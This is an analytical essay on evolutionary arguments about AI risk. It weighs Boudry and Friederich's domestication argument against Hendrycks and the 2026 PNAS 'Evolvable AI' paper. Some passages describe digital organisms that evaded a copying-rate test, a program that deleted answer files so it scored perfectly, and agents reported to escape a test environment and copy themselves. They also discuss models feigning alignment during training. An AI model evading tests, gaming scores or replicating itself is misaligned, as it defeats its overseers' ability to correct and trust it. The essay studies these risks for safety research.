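The objection succeeds against Hendrycks's short argument, which doesn't show that blind selection will shape AI. It is weaker against his longer story, in which competing companies choose deceptive agents because those agents win. People already do the selecting in that story, so Boudry and Friederich need a separate argument that people would choose better.

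### Competition in aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich draw this argument from the history of other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer over the decades. They attribute this to better physics and engineering, national and international regulation, and passengers who avoid airlines they think unsafe. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious failures in the airline's security, and the resulting legal settlements helped to bankrupt it.

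Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents. Critics had predicted that rival operators would cut corners to build cheap reactors quickly. Engineers' estimates of how often a reactor core would be damaged have also fallen. Some analysts argue that the rules are now too strict and have held back a clean source of power.

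These cases refute the idea that competition always erodes safety, but neither shows competition producing safety on its own. In a 2025 essay about the paper, Boudry credits the growing safety of nuclear power mainly to public fear of radiation, which led to strict regulation. Airline customers are on board when a plane crashes, so they have a strong reason to care about safety. But the buyer of an AI agent may want it to mislead other people, such as the buyer's customers or a regulator, and would then have no reason to punish deception. Airlines also learned from accidents that each harmed a limited number of people, while the harm from the worst accident with a very capable AI might not be limited.

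Boudry and Friederich concede two important differences between AI and these technologies. The first is that AI has a wider range of uses. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on known failures, such as a loss of coolant, and known steps towards a bomb, such as enriching uranium. AI could help someone make a biological weapon, concentrate power in a few hands or seize computing resources for itself, and nobody can list every danger in advance. They reply that wide use also brings many kinds of testing and regulation, each favouring some trait that people want. It may be hard to make such systems safe, but Boudry and Friederich see no reason why wide use would favour selfishness in particular.

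The other difference is that engineers know why a reactor works but can't fully explain why a large model gives the answers it does. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders were in the same position for thousands of years, since they knew that traits run in families but didn't know about DNA. Selection can therefore work without an understanding of the mechanism, though some of the breeders' experiments went wrong. New varieties of potato sometimes turned out to be poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a breeder who doesn't understand the mechanism may learn of the poison only when somebody falls ill.

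Rivalry between countries is a harder case, because governments care more about winning than about pleasing consumers. Boudry answers in his 2025 essay that no government wants an AI that might turn against it, even if it wants one that kills its enemies. This is true, but Hendrycks worried that a government facing defeat might knowingly accept that risk.

### What selection acts on in machine learning

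The engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI development doesn't produce the kind of individual that a survival instinct could help. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, quotes him as saying that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, network designs and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures." Training adjusts a model's weights to raise a score, and the model doesn't have to find food or escape predators for training to continue. A finished product may also combine dozens of models that each run briefly for one task and then stop, leaving no lasting individual that could benefit from self-preservation.

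Drexler's point shows that training differs greatly from life in the wild. It doesn't rule out selection for harmful traits, because the thing that gets copied need not be the thing that acts. For example, selection among genes produced animals that run from predators. Companies also choose between whole models when they decide which to sell and develop further. If customers prefer a model that flatters them, its developer may make the next one flatter them too, even if no instance lasts longer than a minute.

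*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, by Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, traces the survival instinct back to metabolism. A living thing dies unless it constantly takes in energy and rebuilds its own parts, a process called autopoiesis, or self-production. Evolution gave animals internal substitutes for natural selection, which correct mistakes before they are fatal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Heylighen argues that fear, hunger and the desire for status belong to the same system.

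A language model produces answers for people and does not maintain itself. If the electricity fails, it stops until the data centre's staff restart it. Its goals come from its users, so Heylighen concludes that it has no reason to dominate anyone. On this view, the greater danger is its tendency to please, which has already led chatbots to encourage some users' delusions and suicidal thoughts.

This argument fits a chatbot that waits for questions better than an agent that works unsupervised for days. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, such an agent might try to keep its computing power and access to its tools because it needs them for its task. Heylighen rejects the thesis because it assumes an agent that maximises a single measure of value, and the real world contains too many possible outcomes for any computer to work out such a measure. But an agent can recognise that it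 needs access to its tools to finish its task without calculating every outcome.

People might also give an AI drives that evolution did not give it. *Instrumental succession* (2026) accepts that today's AIs have only the goals people give them. It argues that the people who control a powerful AI will secure resources and new capabilities for it, because these help it do its job, and will gradually build into it the capacity to pursue them for itself. On this account, the AI could come to seek power without blind selection, because its owners found that useful.

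### The objections of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry

The most detailed criticism of the domestication argument comes from *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026 by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They warn about AI systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which an open environment does the selecting. This distinction is close to the one between domesticated and blind evolution, but they think it gives people less protection than Boudry and Friederich suppose. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their objections and answers them.

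#### Many uncoordinated selectors

Müller and colleagues object that the comparison with breeding assumes central control. They think AI selection looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Even if a company selects for docility, the platforms that later use its models may favour whatever holds attention or gets past filters, and adversaries may favour skill at attacking others.

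Boudry replies that breeding never had central control either. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the old crops and breeds, often unintentionally, and their different tastes produced many kinds of dog. Having many different selectors should therefore make it less likely that all AIs will become selfish. He accepts that bad actors will breed harmful AIs, but he compares these to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive. The harm comes from the companies' desire for profit, not from blind evolution.

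He is right that a crowd of human selectors differs from a wild environment, but variety protects people only where the selectors want different things. If most companies want agents that need less supervision, their choices will all favor the same traits. The reply also weakens the original argument. Boudry and Friederich expect domestication to prevent selfishness because people have foresight, but Darwin's unconscious breeders changed their animals without foreseeing the result. Customers who choose an agent for its low price are not thinking ahead about its honesty either, so calling the process domestication does not show that people will choose well.

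#### Selection for cognitive capacity

Farmers have selected for the colour of fur, the taste of milk and the size of corn stalks. None of these traits helps an animal or plant escape from a farm. Müller and colleagues argue that AI developers will instead select for cognitive capacity, which will reduce the cognitive advantage that lets people stay in control. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research draws the same contrast and expects cleverer AIs to become better at deceiving people.

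Boudry responds with the example of chess programs. Developers have selected them for strength for decades, and they now easily beat the best human players, but they are no harder to control than they used to be. He concludes that a desire for dominance doesn't come with intelligence. He thinks somebody would have to program it, or it would have to arise over thousands of generations of blind selection.

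Chess programs show that a system can be very good at one thing without being ambitious. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, and playing better would not help it get past a security system. A general-purpose agent that writes code and finds software flaws learns such skills through its ordinary work. A reader's comment under Boudry's essay says that agents using OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They did not need a desire for dominance to do this. The chess reply therefore answers the claim that capable AIs will want to escape, but not the claim that they will be harder to contain.

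Müller and colleagues overstate the contrast with farm animals, since breeders also selected dogs for tameness, which makes them easier to control. AI companies likewise select for both capability and obedience. Suppose 1,000 variants of an agent are in use, and half are more capable than the rest. If 20 per cent of the more capable variants and 10 per cent of the others sometimes evade their controls, the overall share is 15 per cent. If customers then copy each of the more capable variants three times and each of the others once, 350 of the 2,000 copies, or 17.5 per cent, will evade their controls, although nobody wanted this. But if testers find and delete half of those 350, the share falls below 10 per cent. The outcome depends on how strongly capability and evasion are correlated and how much evasion the testers can detect.

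#### Evaluators who see only outward behaviour

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that as AI systems become more complex, nobody will understand their inner workings, so people will have to judge them by their behaviour, or phenotype. They doubt that this will be enough, because tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They add that there is a trade-off between usefulness and controllability, so developers will be tempted to accept a system that is harder to control if it is more useful.

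In his reply, Boudry repeats that breeders knew nothing of genetics and judged dogs entirely by appearance and behaviour, but still produced tame dogs. He grants that the method carries some risk.

The comparison works for common faults, since a breeder soon learns which dogs often bite, but it is much weaker for rare ones. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in every 100,000 tasks, and its developer tests it on 10,000. There is about a 90 per cent chance that the tests reveal no failure. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day. A dog with a hidden fault can hurt only the people near it, but every copy of a model has the same fault, and thousands of copies may be at work in hospitals and banks. Boudry's replies do less to answer this objection than the other two.

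He also cites the writer Will Rinehart, who observes that newer models score better on tests of alignment (how far a model behaves as people intend), and that competition has pushed companies to build better tools for aligning models. These scores are evidence that companies select against bad behaviour, but they have the same limitation because they come from tests of behaviour.

### Whether an AI could deceive its breeders

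Unlike dogs, which don't know what their breeders want, an AI that understood how people select models could behave well during tests to survive them, and so escape the effects of domestication. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish AI with enough understanding would do this. But they argue that such an AI must already be selfish, or it would have no reason to hide anything, so using deception to explain how AI becomes selfish would be circular. They add that for the process to count as Darwinian, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no good reason to expect this.

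The charge of circularity is too strong, because every Darwinian explanation starts with variation that selection did not create. If training sometimes produced a slightly selfish model by accident, it would not be circular to ask whether that model would spread. Tests that caught only careless deceivers would then leave the careful ones in place.

Their claim that selfishness would need many generations of undetected growth is better founded. A screening test that catches most selfish models makes selfishness rarer, even if the few that remain hide it well. Those few could become common only if concealed selfishness gave them an advantage that honest models lacked. Hendrycks describes an agent that breaks the law only when nobody will notice. That agent has such an advantage, but only where detection is poor.

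Boudry has since gone further and denied that current models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth whose wing markings mislead predators leaves more offspring, so selection favors the genes for those markings. Boudry thinks a language model gains no such advantage, because its spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. He thinks a model that lies is continuing a story in which a lie would fit, much as it might declare undying love in a romance. If people catch it lying, its developer retrains it.

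This may well explain some of the lies that models tell in staged tests. But whether a deception succeeds still matters. When people who rate answers reward a convincing mistake, training strengthens whatever produced it, and customers who believe a false claim may keep paying for the product that made it. This can make deception more common even if the model has no wish to survive. Müller and colleagues point out that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training.

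### Where the two sides agree

Boudry and Friederich's conclusion applies only while people control which AI systems reproduce. Like Hendrycks, they would expect selfish and aggressive AIs to win if superintelligent systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money. They borrow an example from Domingos, in which an army puts a robot factory in a vast walled jungle and lets millions of robots fight for control of the factory. The winners build the next generation, and the robots become steadily deadlier.

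Boudry and Friederich don't think every loss of human control would lead to this. AIs clever enough to redesign themselves could plan their own evolution, and they see no reason why such planning would be blinder than selection by people. But foresight protects people only if whoever has it cares about them. AIs that bred their own successors might select for traits that suit AIs, just as a dog breeder selects for traits that suit the breeder.

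Boudry denies that current techniques are bringing AI close to uncontrolled evolution. He still wants a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents, and he expects some to get loose eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose.

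## The argument that AI could begin to evolve outside human control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that several trends in AI research could together end human control over selection. Their paper, *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They are less confident than Boudry that AI is still far from uncontrolled evolution. But as Boudry notes, they do not go as far as Hendrycks, who claims that competition between companies already amounts to Darwinian selection.

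### From the breeder to the ecosystem

The breeder scenario has been familiar in computing since the 1960s, when programmers began breeding programs with genetic algorithms. Some now do the same with language models. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists examples from the paper. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt breed the written instructions people give a model. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations, and these rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning.

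In the ecosystem scenario, nobody sets a score. Variants that are better at persisting, spreading, obtaining computing power or getting past restrictions become more common. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, selfish replication in such settings reliably leads to "cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even in very simple systems. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's premise that natural selection tends to produce selfishness, but only for populations that nobody is breeding.

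Müller and his co-authors don't think an AI would have to be very intelligent to be dangerous. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen and made much of the planet uninhabitable for older forms of life, without intending to. Müller and his colleagues therefore suggest watching for the point at which AI can keep evolving greater complexity. They think this may matter more than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The examples show that harm requires neither intelligence nor malice. But the virus and the bacteria came from lineages that had long evolved without anyone's help, whereas AI systems still rely on people for hardware and electricity.

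### Why AI could evolve faster than living things

Animals mostly don't pass on traits they acquire during their lives, so a blacksmith's children are not born with strong arms. AI systems can inherit acquired traits, as the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed animals did. If fine-tuning gives a model a new skill, every later copy of the changed weights has the skill too. Developers can also store what a model has learned in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that other people can attach to their own copies of the model. They can even merge the weights of two models into one. Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming" in an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

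In the Price equation, acquired traits belong to the transmission term. Developers control much of that term in the breeder scenario. In an ecosystem, agents would make the changes themselves, and their copies would inherit any change that helped them spread. Inheriting acquired traits speeds up evolution in both scenarios, but it favours selfishness only if nobody steers the changes towards something else.

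AI could also import existing code, much as bacteria acquire genes for resistance and cancers use developmental programs already in the body's genome. The paper argues that a language model could work out which function it needs to survive and replicate, find code for it on the internet and add that code to itself. Boudry and Friederich would call this less Darwinian than blind mutation, because the variation has a direction. But that direction would not make people safer, since agents that used foresight to spread would still become more common than agents that didn't.

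### Major transitions

In a 1995 book, Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith described a few "major transitions" in the history of life. These are changes in how living things store and pass on information, or in what counts as an individual. In one, DNA replaced the more fragile RNA as the store of genetic information. In another, single cells joined to form animals and plants, whose cells no longer reproduce independently. Brooks, writing in Open Forum, counts seven or eight such transitions in nearly 4 billion years.

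The PNAS paper finds early signs of another major transition. AI systems are growing more complex, developers recombine their parts in new ways, and teams of agents are starting to work as single units. The paper also names two thresholds that AI has not crossed. AI depends on people to maintain it, and companies' rules on deployment still limit open-ended evolution. Brooks adds that greater complexity and new ways of combining parts also occur in ordinary evolution on a smaller scale, so they are weak evidence of a major transition.

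*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes changes that only affect how information is stored from those that also create a new unit of selection. A new unit matters more for selfishness, because parts that can reproduce only together have less to gain by exploiting one another. The evolutionary biologist Rainey (2023) imagines a society that requires parents to pass copies of their personal AI systems on to their children. Selection would then act on each person and AI as a pair, and the two would become increasingly dependent on each other. The precedent is the mitochondrion, once a free-living bacterium, which now supplies energy inside animal and plant cells. Rainey worries that people would end up in the mitochondrion's position. His scenario requires society to tie people and AI together for many human generations, so this danger would develop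 much more slowly than the one in the PNAS paper.

### Evolution inside computers

The main evidence that ecosystems produce selfishness in software comes from digital evolution, in which programs reproduce and mutate inside a computer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such experiments. One of the earliest was Tierra, which Tom Ray built in 1990. Ray wrote a program that copied itself and placed it in a simulated computer where copying sometimes went wrong. He gave the copies no task, but they competed for memory and processor time, and Tierra deleted the oldest programs and those that caused the most errors.

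He expected to spend years adjusting the system, but complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing. Some programs lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. These parasites were shorter than their hosts, so they took less time to copy. Some hosts then evolved a defence against the parasites, and new parasites evolved that could get around it. "Hyper-parasites" captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves. Groups of identical programs evolved to share code to their mutual advantage, until cheats evolved that took processor time from them.

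Tierra shows that parasites and cheats can evolve in software without a selfish designer or any intelligence. Cooperation also evolved, though cheats soon exploited it. The programs harmed only one another, and Ray could have switched off the computer at any time. He also made evolution much easier by starting with a program that already copied itself and by designing a language in which programs often still worked after a mutation, whereas mutations usually break ordinary software.

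Other experiments produced help or deceit depending on the conditions. Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved small robots that had to find food and avoid poison, and that could each switch on a blue light. Under conditions meant to favour altruism, the robots evolved to light up at the food, which guided the others to it. When robots competed, some evolved to light up at the poison, and others lit up at the food but stayed behind it, where their rivals couldn't see the light.

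In another experiment, digital organisms could secrete a molecule that helped their neighbours but put themselves at a disadvantage. When the researchers increased the disadvantage, most populations soon stopped making the molecule. A few kept making it because the genes for secretion often overlapped with genes needed for metabolism, so a mutation that removed one would usually have damaged the other. An AI's helpfulness might survive competition in the same way if it were tied to abilities the AI needed to spread. At present, helpfulness can be separated from those abilities fairly easily, since fine-tuning can change a model's manner and leave most of its abilities intact.

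#### Organisms that behaved differently when tested

The experiment most relevant to AI safety was an accident. Charles Ofria was using Avida, a system like Tierra, in which organisms earn extra processor time by performing tasks and can then copy themselves faster. He wanted to study how organisms withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from evolving faster copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

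Copying rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else. He then changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main environment. The organisms evolved to perform the speed-up tasks only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test and could still copy faster afterwards.

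More tests would have made cheating much less advantageous, but they would also have favoured organisms that cheat more rarely and are harder to catch. Suppose an organism performs a task on a fraction p of occasions, so its chance of passing each test is 1 − p, and its advantage is p multiplied by its chance of passing every test. With one test, the advantage is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. With nine tests, it is p(1 − p)⁹, which peaks at about 0.04 when p is one tenth.

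Rainey tells this story as a warning about self-replicating AI, but leaves out how it ended. After a separate test had failed, Ofria stopped the increase by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the main environment and deleting any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

Ofria's organisms also weaken Boudry and Friederich's argument that an AI would deceive its testers only if it were already selfish. The organisms had no aims and no understanding of the test, yet the test selected for the ones that evaded it. However, they were not fully domesticated, because they copied themselves and Ofria removed only the ones he caught. An AI developer can choose whether to copy a model and can retrain one that fails, so the developer's tests need not put the same steady selection pressure on a population of models.

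It is hard to say how common such surprises are. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and published 32 of them, so their collection excludes uneventful experiments.

#### Replicators that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida both began with a hand-written program that copied itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether such programs could arise by themselves. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs, each 64 characters long, in a very simple programming language. The computer repeatedly joined two programs at random, ran them as one, and separated them again, without scoring them. Programs in this language can overwrite themselves and each other, so both halves could change. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

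Self-copying programs did not arise in every language. In one called SUBLEQ, the shortest one the team could write was 60 characters long, and none appeared by chance even after billions of executions. A variant with a 25-character self-copying program gave the same result. When the team put a self-copying program into either soup by hand, it often took over quickly.

The 2024 paper credited interaction between programs for the appearance of replicators. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same authors, found that interaction was not especially good at producing them. The researchers could now detect a replicator directly, instead of waiting for it to take over. The soup went through about 5 million programs before producing the first one, while random programs in which about half the characters were working instructions yielded one in every 450,000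 with no interaction. But a replicator could spread only if programs interacted.

A modern AI agent is much longer than 64 characters and would never arise by chance. The SUBLEQ experiments suggest that length alone can prevent replicators from arising. This is less reassuring for agents that can write code, because they could assemble a replicator on purpose, and the soups show that a single one may be enough. The 2026 result also gives some support to the PNAS paper's proposals for "gating" replication, such as requiring human approval before an AI deploys a copy of itself. It may be difficult to prevent replicators from appearing, but they do no large-scale harm if they cannot spread.

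### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller and his co-authors say that some AI research is "edging closer" to an ecosystem, and their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. It is named partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are nearly always impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test.

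Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and working methods. Only the code evolves. In each round, the system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent examines the record of its attempts at coding problems, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent then takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores poorly, because a poor design may lead to a better one.

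An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its test score and falls with the number of offspring it already has. After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a collection of software bugs to fix, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it had risen from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The system did worse without the archive, or when a fixed agent made all the changes.

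The process meets all three of Lewontin's conditions: the agents vary, offspring inherit their parents' code, and some agents leave more offspring than others. But people chose both benchmarks and wrote the rule for choosing parents, which the agents could not change. Boudry is therefore right to call this domestication, even though the breeding runs automatically. The process does resemble natural selection in one way, because an agent that lost the ability to edit code would leave no descendants, however well it did otherwise. The system therefore also selects for the ability to keep producing new versions.

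Later systems have changed how agents are selected and modified. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by the productivity of whole branches of the family tree. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This gives agents more control over variation, but the process is still breeding as long as people set the score and decide which agents to keep.

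Agents could also interfere with the score. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a program that evolved repairs for faulty software. In one experiment, it scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many obviously broken candidates suddenly had perfect scores. One of them had deleted the answer files, and without them the scoring program gave every candidate full marks. The researchers had not handed over control of selection, but for a while the score did not favor working repairs over broken ones. They found the fault by inspecting the winners, which would be harder if the winners were long programs written by other AIs.

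### Why imperfect containment would select for resistance

If self-copying AIs escaped human control, people would try to delete them. The PNAS paper warns that any method that failed to delete them all would favour the AIs best able to survive it, just as widespread use of antibiotics favours resistant bacteria.

Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent are loose on the internet, and ten of them have a heritable change that hides them from a security scan. The scan deletes 99 per cent of the others, leaving about 100 ordinary copies and the ten hidden ones, so the hidden share rises from 0.1 to 9 per cent. If the survivors multiply back to 10,000 at equal rates and the scan runs again, the hidden share rises to 91 per cent. The scan still deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies, but few of those remain.

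Only 110 copies remained after the first scan, and a second, unrelated method that caught 99 per cent of them would probably have left one or none. Doctors combine drugs for the same reason, since few bacteria resist both. Containment selects for resistance only if some copies survive, keep copying themselves, and pass on their differences. A prompt and thorough response could leave no survivors, although people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox.

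### Models that copy themselves

Müller and colleagues cite two studies in their July 2026 reply to Boudry. In one, AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. In the other, they exploited security weaknesses to copy themselves without permission. Readers commenting on Boudry's essay *What Does AI Want?* also point to OpenAI agents that they say broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

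One of those readers argues that the OpenAI agents were already preserving and replicating themselves, which would make the incident an early case of evolution. The evidence falls short of this. An agent that copies its weights produces an exact descendant, which is a kind of heredity, but selection also requires heritable differences between copies that affect how many further copies each one leaves. Neither the studies, as Müller and colleagues describe them, nor the readers' comments on the Hugging Face incident report such differences. They do show that AI systems have some of the skills a self-sustaining population would need.

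Müller and colleagues accept this, writing that self-copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. Their April paper said that no known agent was capable of full self-replication. This is consistent with the studies they cite in July only if full self-replication includes keeping a working copy supplied with computing power, without which it has no lasting lineage.

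The skills still matter because an agent would have them before selection begins. In Boudry and Friederich's account, an AI becomes dangerous by evolving in the wild for many generations. But an agent that learned from its ordinary training to find security flaws would enter the wild with abilities that no virus had at the start.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his essay on the paper into a letter, "Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat", which PNAS published with the authors' reply in July 2026. His main point, as the title suggests, was that the three had overstated how close the danger was.

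Müller and colleagues answered with the precautionary principle. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They argued that, since some experts think AI could lead to the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They were also alarmed that their intuition agreed with that of Hendrycks, who has experience building AI.

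Boudry replied that people who apply the precautionary principle weigh the dangers of a new technology but not the harm of doing without it. Fear of nuclear power kept coal plants running, and their pollution killed tens of thousands of people. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine because of rare blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. He accepts that a narrower principle, such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "anti-catastrophe principle", may be reasonable for catastrophes that are extreme and irreversible. But he doubts that AI experts are the right people to judge the risk of an AI catastrophe, because that requires knowing what it means for a system to have goals, which psychologists and biologists understand better.

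That last objection applies better to engineers than to his actual opponents, since Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists. He has the stronger case on costs, because under the Rio wording measures should be cost-effective, whereas planning for the worst outcome that any expert predicts could justify almost any measure.

The disagreement matters less for some policies than others. Both sides would ban the release of self-copying agents, and doing so would harm society very little. The three authors also want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", according to the announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Taken literally, that would prevent anyone from freely copying an open-weight model, and people would lose many harmless uses. Rana and Singh (2026) responded to the same paper in *Evolvable AI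 needs operational risk thresholds*, asking for measurable thresholds so that regulators would know when such controls were warranted.

#### The "Wuhan moment"

In their April paper, the three authors had asked whether the world was getting closer to "a kind of Wuhan moment", after the city where the COVID-19 pandemic began. Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved for hundreds of millions of years to infect animals, while people had controlled the evolution of AI from the start. In their reply, the three authors agreed about the virus but said he had misread the comparison. They meant that scientists had known all the conceivable routes to a new animal-borne disease before the pandemic, and that stricter rules could have constrained those routes.

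Boudry doubts this too. He expects feral AI to be as hard to predict as the coronavirus pandemic. Many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic, and nobody could have predicted the mutations that made this coronavirus so successful. A ban on markets selling exotic animals would have reduced the risk without removing it.

The authors now use the comparison to argue for early regulation, and no longer to suggest that an outbreak is near. But Boudry's point about history is weaker for AI than for viruses. A virus can acquire a new ability only through mutation or by picking up genes, whereas people deliberately train AI systems to write code and solve problems. An AI could therefore become good at spreading without a long period of evolution in the wild. If feral AI is hard to predict, that is a reason for more caution.

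### Computer viruses as a precedent

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest existing thing to feral AI. Malware and security software have competed for decades without a truly catastrophic result. New viruses have the advantage for a while, and some alter their own code to avoid detection, but defenders update their tools long before any virus reaches every computer. He expects feral AI to follow the same pattern, with well-behaved AIs helping to hunt down the others. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey, so the threat would be existential only if one AI improved so fast that nobody had time to respond.

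Malware is evidence that copying alone does not lead to runaway evolution. Viruses have copied themselves across vast numbers of machines without turning into an ecology like Tierra's, probably because most copy themselves without mutating, and random changes usually break ordinary software. Self-altering viruses mainly change their appearance. Any new abilities come from the programmers who write them, so the long stalemate has been between those programmers and the ones who write defenses.

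For the same reason, the history of computer viruses is a poor guide to software that could improve itself. An agent that rewrote its own code, tested the result and passed on what worked would not have to wait for a human author or a lucky mutation. The Darwin Gödel Machine already does this under supervision. Defenders would have similar tools, and probably more computing power, so they might well keep up. But that depends on the relative strength of future attackers and defenders, which is hard to predict from decades of simpler viruses.

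Boudry mentions early humans as one exception to his rule about predators. They drove several species of large animals to extinction, which he attributes to the unusual gap in intelligence between hunter and prey. He replies that feral AIs would face other AIs of similar ability. That would protect people only if the AIs on their side stayed loyal and capable.

A reader of *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* makes a more hopeful comparison, between an escaped AI and a feral dog. Wolves have never been under human control, but feral dogs descend from pets. They may be more aggressive than pets, but they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. An escaped AI would likewise start with whatever docility its developers had trained into it. How long that docility lasted would depend on whether it slowed the AI's copying and how easily later versions could lose it.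 A dog takes a year or more to produce the next generation, while an AI agent could revise its own instructions in minutes. Someone who released an AI on purpose could also remove its docility first.

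## Whether training an AI resembles the evolution of human motives

The hope that an escaped AI would stay docile assumes that training made it docile. A second evolutionary analogy gives reason to doubt that assumption. It compares evolution to a single training run, whereas Hendrycks's argument is about a population of competing AIs. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, yet people want food, love, music and much else, and many use contraception to have sex without having children. Similarly, an AI rewarded in training for pursuing one goal might come to want another.

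"Risks from Learned Optimization", a 2019 paper by the AI researcher Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, gave this argument its standard form. On hard tasks, training may produce a model that plans, meaning that it compares possible actions by how well they serve some goal. Training does not guarantee that this goal matches the score that training raises. Developers therefore need a score that captures what they want, which the paper calls outer alignment, and a model that aims at what the score rewards, which it calls inner alignment.

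Suppose training rewards a model for getting out of mazes, and every exit in the training mazes has a green sign above it. A model whose goal is to get out and a model whose goal is to reach green signs will earn the same score, so the score doesn't favour either one. They will behave differently only in a maze with a green sign somewhere other than the exit. Sex and reproduction were similarly hard to separate for most of human history, until reliable contraception became available.

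The 2019 paper also describes a worse possibility, in which a model with the wrong inner goal recognizes that it is in training and scores well to keep training from changing that goal. Contrary to Boudry and Friederich's charge of circularity, such a model would only need to have a goal its developers did not intend, and would not already have to be selfish.

### The sharp left turn

In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that he expects an AI's abilities to improve suddenly across many fields at once, and its good behaviour to fail at the same moment. He calls this the "sharp left turn". In a passage reprinted in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a 2023 dialogue on the forum LessWrong, Soares points out that apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. They can't reason about how either helps spread their genes. People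 can, but gaining that ability didn't make them care about spreading their genes. "Instead, they invent condoms," Soares writes. An AI that behaves well while it has few options may likewise behave very differently once it has many.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky make a similar argument about food in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to energy-rich food, but people now make sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. Someone who knew only that evolution favoured animals that found enough energy would probably not have predicted sucralose. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that nobody can predict what a very capable AI would want, and that the future it wanted would almost certainly not include people.

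The second half of that conclusion needs more support than the first. People's enjoyment of sucralose shows that a desire can be satisfied without serving the purpose it evolved for, but not how far desires usually depart from that purpose. Most people still eat enough to live, and most still want children.

### What corresponds to the genome

Much of the disagreement arises because some people compare AI training to human evolution, while others compare it to a single human lifetime.

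| Human case | Training as evolution | Training as a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Researchers choosing among designs |
| Genome | The model's weights | The training code, including the score |
| Learning during life | Learning while in use | Training |
| Adult brain | The model at work | The trained weights |
| Culture | Notes and data that models leave for other models | Training data from earlier people and models |

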